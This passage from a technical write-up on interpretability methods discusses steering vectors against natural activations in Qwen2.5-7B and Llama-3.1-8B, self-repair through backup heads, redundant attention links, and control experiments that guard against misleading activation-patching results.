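The two edits have more in common than the small share suggests. A random direction would have only 16/3,584, or about 0.4%, of its squared length in that subspace, so the steering vector has at least 12 times the share expected by chance. It was also 2.19 times as long as the state edit. If these typical figures hold together on individual examples, steering moves the state 2.19 × 0.254, or about 56%, as far along the state edit's direction as the state edit does. That might be enough to flip a single bit.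 Removing the steering vector's component along that direction and repeating the test would show how much the 64% depends on it.

A second experiment compared steering against the model's own activations in ordinary word tasks. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, and the steering vector was meant to restore the correct task. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the gain from replacing the final token's vector, after every remaining layer, with the corresponding vector from the correctly ordered prompt.

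| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Correct prompt's vector, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Another task's steering vector, same length | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction, same length | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural difference between the prompts. At the natural size they had almost no effect, so their success at full strength doesn't show that they restore the state the model normally has at that point. The effect was specific to the right vector in Llama, but in Qwen a vector for a different task worked at least as well.

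The weak effect of the correct prompt's own vector limits the comparison. It suggests that the model doesn't hold the whole task at that token and layer, so a natural-sized edit had little to restore. The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it can't establish how often steering behaves this way. It does show that a very unnatural edit can have a high success rate.

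### When an edit changes nothing

A failed intervention doesn't prove that a component is unused, because the rest of the network may compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that removing a component can activate later components that are normally inactive. The IOI circuit contains backup name movers, which perform some of the main name movers' function when those are missing.

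Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right name, and a backup head adds 1.5 only when the first head is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Researchers could recover the full 2 by calculating the head's direct contribution to the logits, or by ablating it while holding the outputs of all later components at their values from the normal run.

Redundancy hides a component even without such a response. If two heads carry the same name and either is enough to produce the correct answer, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will dismiss both.

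Shih and colleagues cut attention links, each from one token to another in a single layer, and measured how much of the state edit's effect was lost. In Q8, cutting one link in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In D8, cutting any single link removed at most about 24%, but cutting four together removed 68.7% on average.

Across the eight D8 data splits used for confirmation, the four links together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The link in layer 23 seemed minor alone, accounting for 0.069 of the effect on the researchers' scale, but leaving it out of the set of four reduced the effect by 0.258. Ranking the links by single ablations would have put it last. The set also had more effect than 99.6% of 1,000 random sets of four links, although at least one random set did more damage. The four links are therefore an important route, but not necessarily the only one.

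Searching too few directions can also give a false negative. In D8, the direction with the largest average differences was not the one the model used. Editing only that direction, the strongest in the subspace, failed and even tended to move the model away from the intended state. Adding a second direction produced the full effect.

### Controls

To rule out the patching illusion, a researcher can project the edited direction onto the subspace that the head's value matrix reads, rescale it to length one, and repeat the patch. In the running example, this turns (0,1,1)/√2 into (0,1,0), and the effect disappears. A second check is to patch the whole vector. If patching a single direction works but patching the whole vector doesn't, either the direction is misleading or something else in the vector cancels its effect. In either case, the result doesn't justify simply claiming that the component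 carries the variable.

A researcher can separate an edit's effect on content from its effect on routing by running the edit with and without attention patterns frozen in the later layers. Freezing also stops backup heads from compensating by changing where they attend, but their values can still change and MLPs can still respond. If ablating single heads has a small effect, researchers therefore also need to ablate groups of heads.

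Testing random directions of equal length shows whether the result depends on the direction of the edit or only on its size. For a value edit, these directions should come from the part of the residual stream that the head reads, because most of a direction drawn from the whole stream lies outside that part and would not reach the value vector. The controls should also include meaningful directions for unrelated tasks. In Qwen, the random vector had a weak effect, but another task's vector outperformed the correct one.

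Edits should stay within the range of natural activations. The simplest way to ensure this is to swap in a coordinate recorded from a real text. Any scaling should be reported in standard deviations of that coordinate. The whole edited vector needs checking too, as the circle example shows. One check is to compare its distance from the nearest natural vectors with their usual distance from one another.

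Testing on held-out inputs can reveal directions that fit only their training examples. New sentences with the same names are a weak test, because Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfitted when it trained on only a few names. A better test changes the names, wording and topic together, and includes cases where the same edit should lead to different answers. Changing the next move in the state-tracking task provided such cases. A vector that only pushes the model towards one answer would produce that answer whichever move came next.
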